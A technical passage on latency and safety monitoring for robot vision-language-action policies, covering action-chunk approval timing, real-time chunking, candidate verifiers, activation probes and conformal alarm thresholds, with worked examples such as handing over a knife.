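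This approach requires the large model to choose good limits, and the model may estimate poorly how many newtons a bag of chips can bear. Engineers could make this easier by measuring suitable limits in advance for categories such as fragile, hot and sharp, so that the model only has to pick the category. Limits also work only for harm that the robot can measure, so a cap on speed or force will not stop it from dripping raw chicken juice over a salad.

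Designers can also shorten the subgoals so that less can go wrong under each approval, but review then takes up more of the robot's time. If the dishwasher robot waited 0.68 s for a verdict before each of its 61 actions, its four-minute job would take 41 s longer. Splitting every action into four would increase the delay to 166 s, though the robot could avoid some of it by moving while the monitor was judging. Even then, an accident can happen within a single subgoal. The falling cup in the earlier example left the gripper's reach in 64 ms.

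Finally, the fast layer can send reports upwards. The original Helix already outputs a running estimate of its progress on a task, which helps it move on to the next one. This estimate is flawed as a safety report because it comes from the policy itself, which may still report 100% after picking up the wrong object. Direct measurements, such as the grip force or the number of commands that a safety filter had to change, are more trustworthy. If the filter altered a third of the commands in the last second, the plan probably doesn't suit the scene, and a large model should check again.

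But a report describes what has already happened. Tsai and Hariri's present-state monitor, for example, detected 41% of the faults but did not increase the number of completed missions. A report about the grip force would arrive after the robot had crushed the chips, so it would mainly help protect the next bag.

### Handing over a knife

Suppose somebody in a kitchen asks a robot for a knife. The robot picks it up, stops 50 cm from the person with the blade pointing down, extends its arm at 0.1 m/s and lets go.

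| Error | Check that can catch it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking is a small child | large model judging the goal | before the robot touches the knife |
| The plan is to offer the blade first | large model judging the subgoal, if it is in words | before the robot moves |
| The plan is right, but the gripper holds the handle, so the blade will point at the person | vision-language model judging an image | at the stop, before the arm extends |
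| The arm moves too fast or too close to the person's body | fast program enforcing the limits of the approval | within milliseconds |
| The gripper opens before the person has hold of the knife | force check in the gripper | within milliseconds |
| The person suddenly reaches for the blade | no monitor in time | – |

The stop at 50 cm is the best moment for a slow check. The robot can wait fairly safely by holding the knife still and pointed down, and a 0.68 s delay for a direct verdict hardly matters to the person. If the design passes subgoals down as vectors, the monitor can't read them, so this check may also be the first chance to discover that the robot is going to offer the blade.

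The slow monitor is still useful during the five seconds the arm takes to extend. If a child runs into the kitchen, the blade advances about 7.5 cm while the monitor reaches a verdict (0.68 s) and the camera and motors respond (66 ms, as measured on the clothes-folding robot). If the monitor reasoned before giving its verdict, which takes 4.3 s, the blade would advance 44 cm and almost reach the person.

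The fast layer should control when the robot lets go of the knife. Figure reports that Helix 02's fingertips detect forces as small as the weight of three grams, so a robot of this kind could easily feel a person pulling on the handle. A simple rule could keep the gripper closed until the pull has been steady for a tenth of a second. A large model would not improve this decision and would respond too late to prevent a drop.

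Neither layer can respond adequately to the sudden reach, because the hand arrives too soon for a large model, and the blade can still cut after a fast stop. An ordinary force limit doesn't help much either, because an edge can cut at forces that would be harmless from a blunt gripper. Keeping the handle as the nearest part to grab protects the person, and the robot positioned it that way several seconds earlier, when a slow monitor still had time to intervene.

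Even a handle-first plan with strict limits fails if the large model confuses the two ends of the knife. The fast layer would then reliably keep the handle away from the person and present the blade. A second large model given the same image might well make the same mistake. Touch sensors in the fingers would be a better check because they can distinguish a thin metal edge from a handle even when the two look alike in the image.

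## Action chunks as the unit of approval

Action chunks fall between subgoals, which last for seconds, and motor commands, which last for milliseconds. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 Hz covers the next second of movement, during which a 500 Hz joint loop sends 500 motor commands. A monitor that approves the whole chunk makes one decision instead of 500, before the robot moves.

Chunks are also easier to inspect than the vectors inside a system like Helix, because their actions are joint angles, positions or velocities in known units. A program can use them to predict where the arm will be in half a second and how fast it will be moving, and a safety filter can apply barrier constraints to the same numbers.

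The difficulty is that the monitor has to judge each chunk after the policy has computed it and before the robot runs out of approved actions.

### How much delay a chunk can absorb

A chunk contains H actions, one per control step. The robot carries out e of them, called the execution horizon, before it switches to the next chunk. The policy takes d control steps to compute a chunk and the monitor takes m steps to judge it, so the total delay is D = d + m.

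Suppose the camera takes an image at step 0. The approved chunk is ready at step D. By then the robot has carried out D actions from the previous chunk, so the first D actions of the new one are out of date and the robot skips them. It then carries out e more. The chunk has to be long enough for both:

D + e ≤ H

The robot switches again at step D + e, so work on the next chunk has to start D steps earlier, at step e. If the policy and the monitor handle only one chunk at a time, they are busy with the first one until step D, and therefore

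e ≥ D

Both conditions can hold only if D ≤ H/2, so the policy and the monitor together may take at most half the length of a chunk. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) gives the same conditions for a policy without a monitor, with d in place of D.

The conditions also determine how quickly the robot can react. If a hand appears just after the image is taken at step 0, the first image that shows it comes at step e, and the robot starts the chunk based on that image at step e + D. The worst-case reaction therefore takes about e + D steps. Because e is at least D, the worst case is at least 2D steps, and each extra millisecond of judging adds two milliseconds to that minimum.

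With H = 50 at 50 Hz, each step lasts 20 ms, and a policy that needs 80 ms, like Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on an RTX 4090, takes 4 steps. A monitor that takes 100 ms adds 5 steps, so D = 9 and the fastest reaction takes 18 steps, or 360 ms. A larger monitor that takes 550 ms, the kind that low-compute proxy monitors are meant to replace, adds 28 steps after rounding up. D is then 32, more than half of H.

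| Monitor | D | Shortest possible e | Fastest reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 160 ms |
| 100 ms, one chunk at a time | 9 | 9 | 360 ms |
| 100 ms, policy computes the next chunk meanwhile | 9 | 5 | 280 ms |
| 550 ms, one chunk at a time | 32 | – | impossible |
| 550 ms, two copies working in turn | 32 | 14 | 920 ms |
| 550 ms, seven copies working in turn | 32 | 4 | 720 ms |

Extra copies of the monitor let the robot start new chunks more often, but each verdict still takes 550 ms. Using more than seven copies doesn't help, because the policy can't produce chunks any faster. These times also exclude braking and the delay from the camera and motors, which was 66 ms on the clothes-folding robot.

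Overlapping reviews create another problem because the policy has to start generating each chunk before the monitor has approved or rejected the previous one. If the monitor then rejects the earlier chunk, the later one begins from a position the robot never reaches, and the policy has to start again.

Even with one chunk at a time, a refusal uses up time. The robot can carry on with the rest of its last approved chunk while the policy tries again, and it can survive k refusals in a row without running out of actions if

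e + (k + 1) × D ≤ H

With D = e = 9 and H = 50, that allows three refusals. Whether the robot should continue with the old chunk depends on why the monitor refused the new one. If the new chunk was clumsy, the old one is probably still fine. If a child has put a hand on the worktop, the old chunk is dangerous too, and the robot should go to a holding state. A yes-or-no output from the monitor doesn't give the robot enough information to distinguish these cases.

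### Joining one chunk to the next

The conditions guarantee that the robot always has an approved action to carry out, but not that consecutive chunks fit together. Black and colleagues give an example in which the current chunk moves an arm over an obstacle and the next moves it under. Switching chunks midway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two may steer it into the obstacle.

Their method, real-time chunking, makes the policy compute each new chunk as a continuation of the old one. It works as follows:

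1. While the robot is carrying out one chunk, a background program takes the latest observation and the actions that remain.
2. The program estimates the coming delay by taking the longest of the recent ones.
3. It fixes the new chunk's actions for that delay to the old chunk's values, since the robot will carry those out anyway.
4. It pulls the following actions towards the old plan, with a weight that falls off exponentially. The last few actions, which lie beyond the end of the old chunk, are free.
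5. The policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk in several passes. In each pass, a correction moves the draft towards the old actions according to their weights.
6. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

For a robot with a monitor, the fixed part has to cover D steps instead of d. With the 100 ms monitor and e = 9, the first 9 actions would be fixed, the next 32 would lean towards the old plan and the last 9 would be free.

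Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 ms of artificial delay, which affects the robot much as a monitor would, though they didn't use a monitor. The policy was π0.5 with 50 actions per chunk at 50 Hz, and the total delay was about 6 steps with nothing added, 11 with 100 ms and 16 with 200 ms. Over 480 attempts at six tasks, including lighting a candle and plugging in a network cable, real-time chunking worked as quickly with the added delay as without it. A robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate badly enough to trigger their protective stop. The extra corrections in real-time chunking raised the policy's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

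A monitor whose delay varies would be harder to accommodate. If a verdict takes longer than any recent one, the robot keeps executing the old chunk past the fixed part, and the new chunk may no longer follow smoothly from the old one.

Real-time chunking joins each chunk to the previous one while the policy computes it, so a monitor can judge the finished sequence. Software that blends two chunks afterwards produces a movement that the monitor has not approved, even if it approved both chunks separately.

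### Correcting actions after approval

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared real-time chunking with three other ways of coping with delay. The first trains the policy to continue from actions the robot has already committed to. The second, VLASH, predicts where the robot will be when the chunk starts and gives the policy that position instead of the current one. The third, A2C2, the method from Sendai and colleagues, leaves the chunk as it is and uses a small network to correct each action just before the robot carries it out.

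The table shows approximate success rates on 40 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each task for every delay. A chunk had 50 actions.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chunks without adjustment | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Continuation learned in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for long delays | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

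VLASH's result is an upper bound, because the simulation gave it the robot's true future position. Real-time chunking did far worse here than in Black and colleagues' tests on real arms. The policy was much smaller, and the simulation imitated delay by feeding the policy old observations while the robot still carried out all 50 actions, which a real robot with a 20-step delay could not do. The table is therefore not a forecast for any particular robot, but it does show that tolerance of delay depends heavily on the policy and the set-up. A 9-step delay is well within the tested range, but the 32-step delay from a 550 ms monitor is far outside it.

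A2C2's network receives the newest camera image, the planned action and that action's place in the chunk, and outputs a small correction to add to the action. Sendai and colleagues trained it on the difference between the policy's planned action and the human demonstrator's action. It raised the success rate from 64% to 84% on one set of simulated tasks, with a 10-step delay and 40 actions carried out from each chunk. Agouzoul measured 7.3 ms per correction on an RTX 3090, which fits easily into a 20 ms step.

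This complicates matters for a monitor that approves chunks, because the robot no longer does exactly what the monitor approved. One remedy is to cap the corrections. If the software keeps the gripper within 1 cm of the approved path, the monitor can judge the path with a 1 cm margin around it. The cap has to apply to the accumulated deviation, because when actions are velocities, 40 small corrections in the same direction can add up to a large deviation. A tight cap would also reduce the benefit of the corrections, and none of these experiments measured by how much.

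Two other methods avoid late corrections. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the policy with randomly chosen delays and ignores errors in the actions the robot would have skipped, so one policy can handle many delays with no extra computing time. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) predicts what the camera will show when the chunk starts, mainly from the movements the robot has already committed to. A monitor could use such a prediction to judge whether the arm will be in the right place, but it would be a poor way to check for people, since the robot's movements contain no information about someone about to walk in.

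### Choosing with a newer image

A delay can also be useful, because the camera keeps taking images while the policy computes. In *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the policy computes several candidate chunks from one image, and an image taken one step before the switch to a new chunk is used to choose among them.

The policy itself does the choosing. It belongs to the same family as the one in real-time chunking, which turns random noise into actions. To score a candidate chunk A, the program mixes it with noise ε in a proportion τ:

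x = (1 − τ) × A + τ × ε

The direction that leads from the candidate to the noise is ε − A. The policy, given the newer image o, predicts its own direction v for the same mixture. The score is the squared difference, added up over several values of τ:

E = Σ ‖v(x, τ, o) − (ε − A)‖²

A low score means the candidate resembles what the policy would produce from the newer image. The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest score.

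On three real tasks (toasting bread, loading a dishwasher and pouring coffee beans), success rose from 60% to 82%, with 150 attempts for each method. When Zhu and colleagues scored the candidates with the old image, success was 64.7%, so most of the gain came from the newer image. In one set of simulated tasks, the gain over a single candidate grew with the delay, reaching 3.5 points for one policy and 5.2 for the other at four steps. At a delay of one step, the "newer" image is the same as the old one, and success fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

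The selection took little extra time. On an RTX 5090, 99% of single chunks were ready within 35 ms, and 99% of selections from four candidates were ready within 60 ms. At 30 Hz, both delays round up to two control steps.

But a low score shows only that the policy is consistent. If it has learned to offer knives blade first, a blade-first chunk will also get a low score. The method also always picks one of the candidates, even if all four are bad. A monitor could remove dangerous candidates while the policy is still processing the newer image, but it would have to be quick, and judging four chunks may take longer than judging one.

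The age of the image matters for monitors too. In the example with the 100 ms monitor, the policy finishes its chunk four steps after the image it started from. If the monitor checks the chunk against a fresh image, it refuses the chunk e + m = 14 steps, or 280 ms, after a hand appears at the worst moment. A new movement from the policy takes 360 ms. The 80 ms head start helps only if a refusal stops the robot.

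### Updating early when the scene changes

According to the inequality, the robot reacts fastest when e is as short as possible. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *React When You Need To* that this can make the task fail. Their robot arm used π0.5 with 50 actions per chunk at 30 Hz and a delay of 5 steps. They varied the pause between finishing one chunk and starting to compute the next. With no pause, e equals the delay, the shortest value the inequality allows, and the arm failed to pick up a cube in all 20 attempts. Switching chunks so often disturbed its aim, and the gripper often pressed on the cube and pushed it away.

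Long pauses solved that problem but caused collisions. With a pause of 45 steps, the arm picked up the cube every time and then ran into a moving hand every time.

Wu and colleagues keep the long pause by default and cut it short when the scene changes. A small network compares the current image with the one used to plan the current chunk, up to 15 times a second. If the difference exceeds a threshold twice in a row, the policy starts a new chunk immediately. They trained the network by comparing the policy's planned actions with what human demonstrators did, so a change counts if it made a person move differently from the plan. They set the threshold so that 90% of the network's scores on undisturbed recordings fall below it.

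| When the policy starts a new chunk | Fixed obstacle | Moving hand | Moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the old chunk ends | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| At once (no pause) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| After 5 steps | 30% | 15% | 60% |
| After 45 steps | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| After a change in the scene | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Each figure is the share of 20 attempts in which the arm completed the whole task. Real-time chunking reached 0%, 15% and 40% in the same tests, much worse than one would expect from Black and colleagues' results. The tasks reward careful grasping, so the settings used for real-time chunking may have been poorly suited to them.

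Early updates shorten the reaction time by replacing most of e with the time needed to notice the change. Two comparisons take about 0.13 s and the policy takes another 0.17 s, so the total is around 0.3 s, instead of up to 1.7 s with the longest pause. The total is longer if the change happens while the policy is computing, because the comparisons and the policy run one at a time on the same graphics card.

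This scheme would suit a slow monitor in calm periods, when it has to judge a new chunk only every second or two. After a change, however, the robot would still have to wait for the monitor, and with the 550 ms monitor from the worked example, it would take about 0.13 + 0.64 = 0.77 s to react. A designer could address this by letting a detected change cancel the current approval, so that the robot slows down at once and waits for the monitor to judge the new chunk. The network would then determine when an approval expires, and it would miss changes unlike those in its training data. Wu and colleagues recorded 200 demonstrations per task, and a home robot faces many tasks.

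### Choosing among candidates with a verifier

A separate model can also compare candidate actions. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier built from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The robot's policy proposes a few actions, a statistical step that takes little compute expands them to 16, and the verifier scores each one. The verifier learned from 20 million comparisons in which the better action was the one closer to what a human operator had done. On unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, the success rate rose from 35% to 60%, with 40 attempts per method.

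RoboMonkey took about 650 ms to sample and score actions on an H100. Because it judges single actions, it can decide on only about 1.5 per second, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less suitable for high-frequency control. Judging whole chunks at the same speed would still be too slow in the worked example, because 650 ms is 33 steps at 50 Hz and the limit for a 50-action chunk is 25.

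The successor, CoVer-VLA, does judge chunks. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to turn an image and an instruction into a vector, and another to turn a chunk of actions into a vector. The verifier scores how well a chunk fits the instruction by how close the two vectors are. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model reasons about the scene and writes several rewordings of the instruction, which keeps that slow work out of the control loop. During the task, the policy proposes chunks for each wording and the verifier picks the best match. On real tasks, this raised success by 45 percentage points over a policy that had received extra training on the same data.

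A robot told to put a plastic container in a drawer may put it in the oven next to the drawer, where it could melt or catch fire. A verifier that checks action chunks against the instruction can catch this mistake. But it doesn't check whether the instruction itself is safe, so if someone asks for the container to go in the oven, the chunk that puts it there gets the highest score.

Much smaller verifiers may be enough for choosing between movements. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 845,000-parameter verifier to choose between two chunks, using recordings of a robot's own successes and failures. In 150 real-world attempts per method, success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. In simulation, it rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, and the median time per decision rose from 681 to 718 ms, most of it spent running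 the policy and the simulator.

GPT-6 Astra took a median of 7.4 s to make each choice, and GPT-5 took 27.7 s. Neither achieved a higher success rate than the small verifier. The simulation paused while they chose, but each chunk on the real robot lasted only about a second. This is good evidence that a large general model is the wrong tool for comparing two lists of motor commands. It is only weak evidence about spotting dangers, because the small verifier learned only to predict whether a task would succeed, and Hsieh and colleagues had to train a separate one for each task.

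### The price of longer chunks

A designer with a slow monitor can make the chunks longer. With D = 32 and one chunk at a time, H has to be at least 64, so the fastest reaction takes 64 steps, or 1.28 s. The policy also has to guess the later actions in a long chunk, because the scene may have changed by the time it carries them out. In Sendai and colleagues' simulation with no delay, a policy that carried out 10 actions per chunk succeeded in 82% of attempts, and one that carried out 50 succeeded in 72%.

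The designer can also play the same chunk more slowly. At 25 Hz each step lasts 40 ms, so the 80 ms policy and the 550 ms monitor need 2 + 14 = 16 steps, which fits a 50-action chunk. The fastest reaction again takes 1.28 s, but the robot moves at half speed. An arm that would normally move at 0.5 m/s covers 32 cm in that time, compared with 64 cm if the designer lengthens the chunk instead. People nearby don't slow down, so this helps mainly when the robot is the one moving towards the hazard. Some tasks, such as tossing or catching, don't work at half speed.

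A chunk also lists only the robot's planned actions. As with the crushed chips, the harm may depend on the object in the gripper, which the chunk doesn't identify. A monitor has to infer such consequences from the image and general knowledge, which is the slow part of its work.

A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, can do some of that inference. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) compares a verifier that receives the proposed action with one that receives a world model's prediction of the result. Both had the same training data and chose from the same candidates. Across 420 simulated tasks, the verifier with the prediction tended to do better, most clearly in the group of tasks built around different objects. But the prediction takes time, which counts as part of m. If it added 100 ms to the 100 ms monitor, D would rise from 9 to 14 steps and the fastest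 reaction time from 360 to 560 ms.

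## Cheap monitors that stand in for a large model

In the worked example with 50-action chunks, a 550 ms monitor slowed the robot's fastest reaction from 160 ms to at least 720 ms. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates a robot's progress on its task from video, takes 550 ms on an A6000 graphics card. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Progress Probes P^2* and compared Robometer with much smaller monitors, most of which take less than a millisecond. A proxy monitor is a small, fast monitor that estimates what a larger monitor or a person would conclude. One that takes less than a millisecond adds almost nothing to the delay of a chunk.

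The proxies that take the least compute need no training. The thesis *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment* describes a program that compares the policy's planned gripper commands with the load and position of the gripper's motor to detect when the fingers have closed on nothing or an object has slipped out. The program then discards the remaining planned actions, makes a short recovery movement and requests a new chunk. When people deliberately caused empty grasps, the success rate of the policy π0.5 rose from 32% to 100%. This works because an engineer can specify in advance which motor readings indicate an empty grasp. Most failures have no such simple sign, so most proxies are trained on recorded runs.

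### Input, output and activations

A proxy can examine the policy's input, its output or the computation in between.

An input monitor, such as AESOP's embedding detector, raises an alarm when the current scene is unfamiliar, even if the scene is harmless. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested three such monitors on a simulated robot that had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The robot still succeeded in 41% of runs, and all three monitors raised a false alarm in every successful run.

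Agia and colleagues' own method, STAC, monitors the output. Consecutive action chunks overlap in time, so the policy plans the same moments twice. A policy that is doing well might go round an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it shouldn't keep switching between the two. STAC samples many possible chunks at each computation and adds up how much the plans for the shared moments have changed:

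η = Σ D(previous plans, new plans)

D is a statistical distance between the two sets of plans. In the box task, STAC classified 96% of runs correctly. Sampling many chunks takes little compute for a small policy but a lot for a VLA. *SAFE* (2025) reports that generating ten chunks instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and a related policy 2.2 times slower.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes two detectors, one of which avoids this overhead by comparing single chunks. It divides the mismatch by the speed of the movement, since an error of a given size matters more when the robot is moving slowly and precisely. Changes of plan are sometimes legitimate, so the detector also smooths its score, giving the old value a weight of 90% at every update. Smoothing slows the detector's response, so if the policy produces a chunk every 0.4 s, the score reflects only about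 two-thirds of a lasting change after 4 s.

Neither method is good at detecting a policy that is consistently wrong. When the robot stalled or drifted off course without moving erratically, STAC caught only 44% of the failures.

The remaining place to look is inside the policy. Its activations are the numbers that its layers compute on the way from camera image to action, and they may contain signs of trouble that don't show in the movement. A probe is a small program that learns to read one quantity from these numbers. The simplest kind is the linear probe:

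φ(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations from one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring φ(z) as close as possible to the known answers for recorded runs. Since the policy computes z anyway, the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation.

However, the probe needs access to the policy's internals and, like a tool for decoding Helix's vectors, may fail after retraining. RoboMonitor uses its own network to process the camera images, which makes it much slower than a probe, at 180 to 200 ms per judgement. But Ajith and colleagues can run it without any access to the policy.

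### A probe for progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe on π0.5 to estimate how much of the task remains. Nobody has to label the recordings. In a successful run of length T, the remaining share at time t is

ζ = 1 − t/T

During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that should remain by then. If successful runs last μ on average, the score is

s = φ(z) − (1 − t/μ)

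If a task normally takes 20 s, half of it should remain after 10 s. A probe estimate of 80% remaining gives a score of 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and no alarm.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful runs of six simulated tasks, then tested it on 600 runs, half of them failures. They compared monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A run's score is the highest it reached at any moment. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

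The probe reached 0.909, and Robometer reached 0.922 after extra training on successes and failures from the same tasks. The probe took 0.026 ms per score, about 20,000 times as fast as Robometer. The table also includes two versions of SAFE, a small network that predicts failure directly from the activations and needs failed runs in its training data. The last two columns use a threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

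| Monitor | Time per score | AUROC | AUROC on tasks left out of training | Failures caught | Average point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.026 ms | 0.909 | 0.900 | 64% | 60% of the way through |
| SAFE, simple network | 0.12 ms | 0.930 | 0.896 | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.18 ms | 0.923 | 0.859 | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer as supplied | 550 ms | 0.779 | – | 33% | 67% |
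| Robometer with extra training | 550 ms | 0.922 | – | 72% | 56% |

STAC, which had done very well on boxes, scored 0.477, no better than guessing. A monitor's success with one policy and set of tasks is evidently a poor predictor of its success with another.

The probe's 0.026 ms is in addition to the time the policy takes to process the camera image, because the probe can't produce a score until that processing is done. It then gets no new activations until the policy runs again.

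The probe's alarms also come late. Halfway through the failed runs, it had caught only 19% of them, and by the end it had still missed 36%. Robometer with extra training did only somewhat better, so the probe's small size can't be the main reason. Some failures hadn't happened yet at the halfway point, so no monitor could have recognised them. The way the score is calculated may also contribute. Once a run has lasted longer than the average success, the expected remaining share falls below zero and the score keeps rising even if the probe's estimate doesn't change. The score then partly measures elapsed time. Failed runs tend to last until time runs out, so elapsed time alone might also have separated many of them from the successes, but Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

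The probe's AUROC was lower, at 0.788, for detecting whether things were going wrong at a particular moment. On a real arm, with 20 runs for each of six tasks, it ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. A value that far below 0.5 means that the probe's score tended to be lower after a failure than before it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to affect the activations much. That is plausible, but the AUROC for the coffee-bean task was 0.84 when they left that task out of training. Such a large difference on 20 runs suggests that neither number is reliable.

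Still, it is impressive that a probe with about 2,000 weights can nearly match a 4-billion-parameter model. This seems to be partly because learning to act made the policy's activations more informative about progress. A probe on the policy, π0.5, explained 83% of the variation in progress, compared with 69% for a probe on the vision-language model from which Physical Intelligence built π0.5.

### Choosing a threshold

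A score becomes an alarm only when somebody sets a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one from recorded successes so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate δ. The engineer collects M successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these M numbers from lowest to highest. The threshold is the number in position

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 possible places in the ranking. Only two of those are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or 3.9%.

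The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough runs. Agia and colleagues used ten successful runs to calibrate their test on a real robot. Even if the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, the method can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing 5% takes at least 19 runs.

*SAFE* uses a version whose threshold varies during a run, because scores drift even when nothing is wrong. The guarantee is similar and has similar limits. It covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also stops holding when conditions change, which is when a monitor is most useful. For example, if a robot moves to a kitchen with different lighting, its runs no longer come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

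The number of warnings also depends on whether the threshold applies to runs or to individual scores. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) placed a black rectangle over part of the camera image of OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, and its success rate fell from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a linear probe distinguished the steps shortly before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. But with the threshold at the 95th percentile of individual scores from runs with unaltered images, the probe averaged 3.32 warnings per run on those same runs.

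Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 runs even with a clear view. But Mahato and Ren counted warnings on the same runs they had used to set the threshold, so new runs could produce more. The AUROC of 0.972 probably overstates the probe's performance too, because its training and test runs started from identical positions. When the image jittered instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

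### Warnings that come before the failure

Recognising a failed run and predicting a failure are different problems, and a probe's training labels determine which one it learns to solve. SAFE is trained on labels for whole runs, so every moment of a failed run counts as failure, including the first few seconds, when the robot may have been doing everything right. Even with these labels, SAFE can recognise failing runs in tasks it wasn't trained on, because activations from failing runs of quite different tasks cluster in the same region. Across three policies and two simulators, the simple version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones.

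*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead marked when each failure began. Marking every recording by hand would take too long, so the detector first learns from rough signs that a program can compute, such as inconsistent chunks, frozen arms and wild movements. People then label only the 15% of runs on which the detector is least certain. On new tasks with π0, its AUROC for individual moments was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for SAFE. But with OpenVLA, its AUROC for whole runs was 0.50, no better than guessing. OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so it has no overlapping chunks to compare.

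In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) also test whether their method, VLA-TuG, raises the alarm no later than the failure. FailureSpot's training labels everything after the onset as failure. VLA-TuG discards that part of the recording and trains only on what came before, on the theory that a probe trained on the aftermath of a failure, such as spilled coffee, learns to recognise the aftermath.

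Gemini, Google's large model, labelled the failure times offline from videos of the runs, at a cost of about one cent per failure. VLA-TuG stands in for Gemini by using a network with 6.6 million parameters that learns to predict those labels. The network takes 0.12 ms on a graphics card, while the robot spends 400 ms on each chunk. The network will also learn any systematic mistakes in Gemini's labels.

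Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold to satisfy two conditions at once:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

The early-detection rate is the share of failures for which the alarm came in time. With δ = 0.1, the engineer can be 90% confident that a particular threshold meets both targets. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 repetitions of the experiment, depending on the targets. Returning no threshold is useful because the engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

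On familiar tasks, the method met both its false-alarm and early-detection targets every time it provided a threshold. On new tasks, where the theory no longer applies, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of cases and the early-detection target in 57 to 90%. Ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of cases on new tasks. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 repetitions, but the difference between the methods is large.

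Even an operator who tolerated many false alarms would get no advance warning of most failures from the probe. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the early-detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. By this measure, VLA-TuG scored 39 to 48% on new simulated tasks. For skills that never appeared in its training, it scored 39%, compared with 30% for the better version of SAFE and 20% for FailureSpot. On a real robot with a new task, it scored 26%, about the same as SAFE.

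The standard for "in time" is also generous, because an alarm at the moment of failure counts as early even though it leaves no time for braking or for the 66 ms that the clothes-folding robot's camera and motors needed. To fit a latency budget, the test would have to require a lead time, such as half a second, and the detection rates would presumably be lower.

### How many alarms are real?

A small error rate per score adds up quickly in a fast loop. If each score has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n scores is

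1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most classifiers. At that rate, a monitor running at 10 Hz produces 600 scores a minute and has a 45% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰) of raising at least one false alarm in that minute. At 500 Hz, it produces 30,000 scores and about 30 false alarms a minute. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% per hour at 10 Hz, the error rate would have to be about one in 700,000.

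A monitor's errors tend to cluster, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a monitor that misjudges one will probably misjudge the other. An operator therefore experiences fewer but longer false alarms than if the errors were independent. Requiring two high scores in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm from 45% a minute to less than 0.1% if errors were independent, but it helps less in practice because a confusing reflection can easily last for a second or more. Calibrating on the highest score of each run avoids the problem, because the limit then applies to the whole run, however its errors cluster.

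Even a 5% limit per run can leave most alarms false. Suppose 5% of a robot's runs fail and the monitor performs like the progress probe, catching 64% of failures at 5% false alarms. Out of 1,000 runs:

- 50 fail, and the monitor catches 32 of them.
- 950 succeed, and the monitor raises a false alarm in about 48 of them.

Only 32 of 80 alarms, or 40%, are real. In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, the share of alarms that are real is

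π × caught / (π × caught + (1 − π) × false alarms)

Half of the runs in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test were failures, and at that rate 93% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. If the robot improves until only 1% of its runs fail, only 11% of the alarms would be real. To make 90% of alarms real when 5% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4% with no loss in detection.

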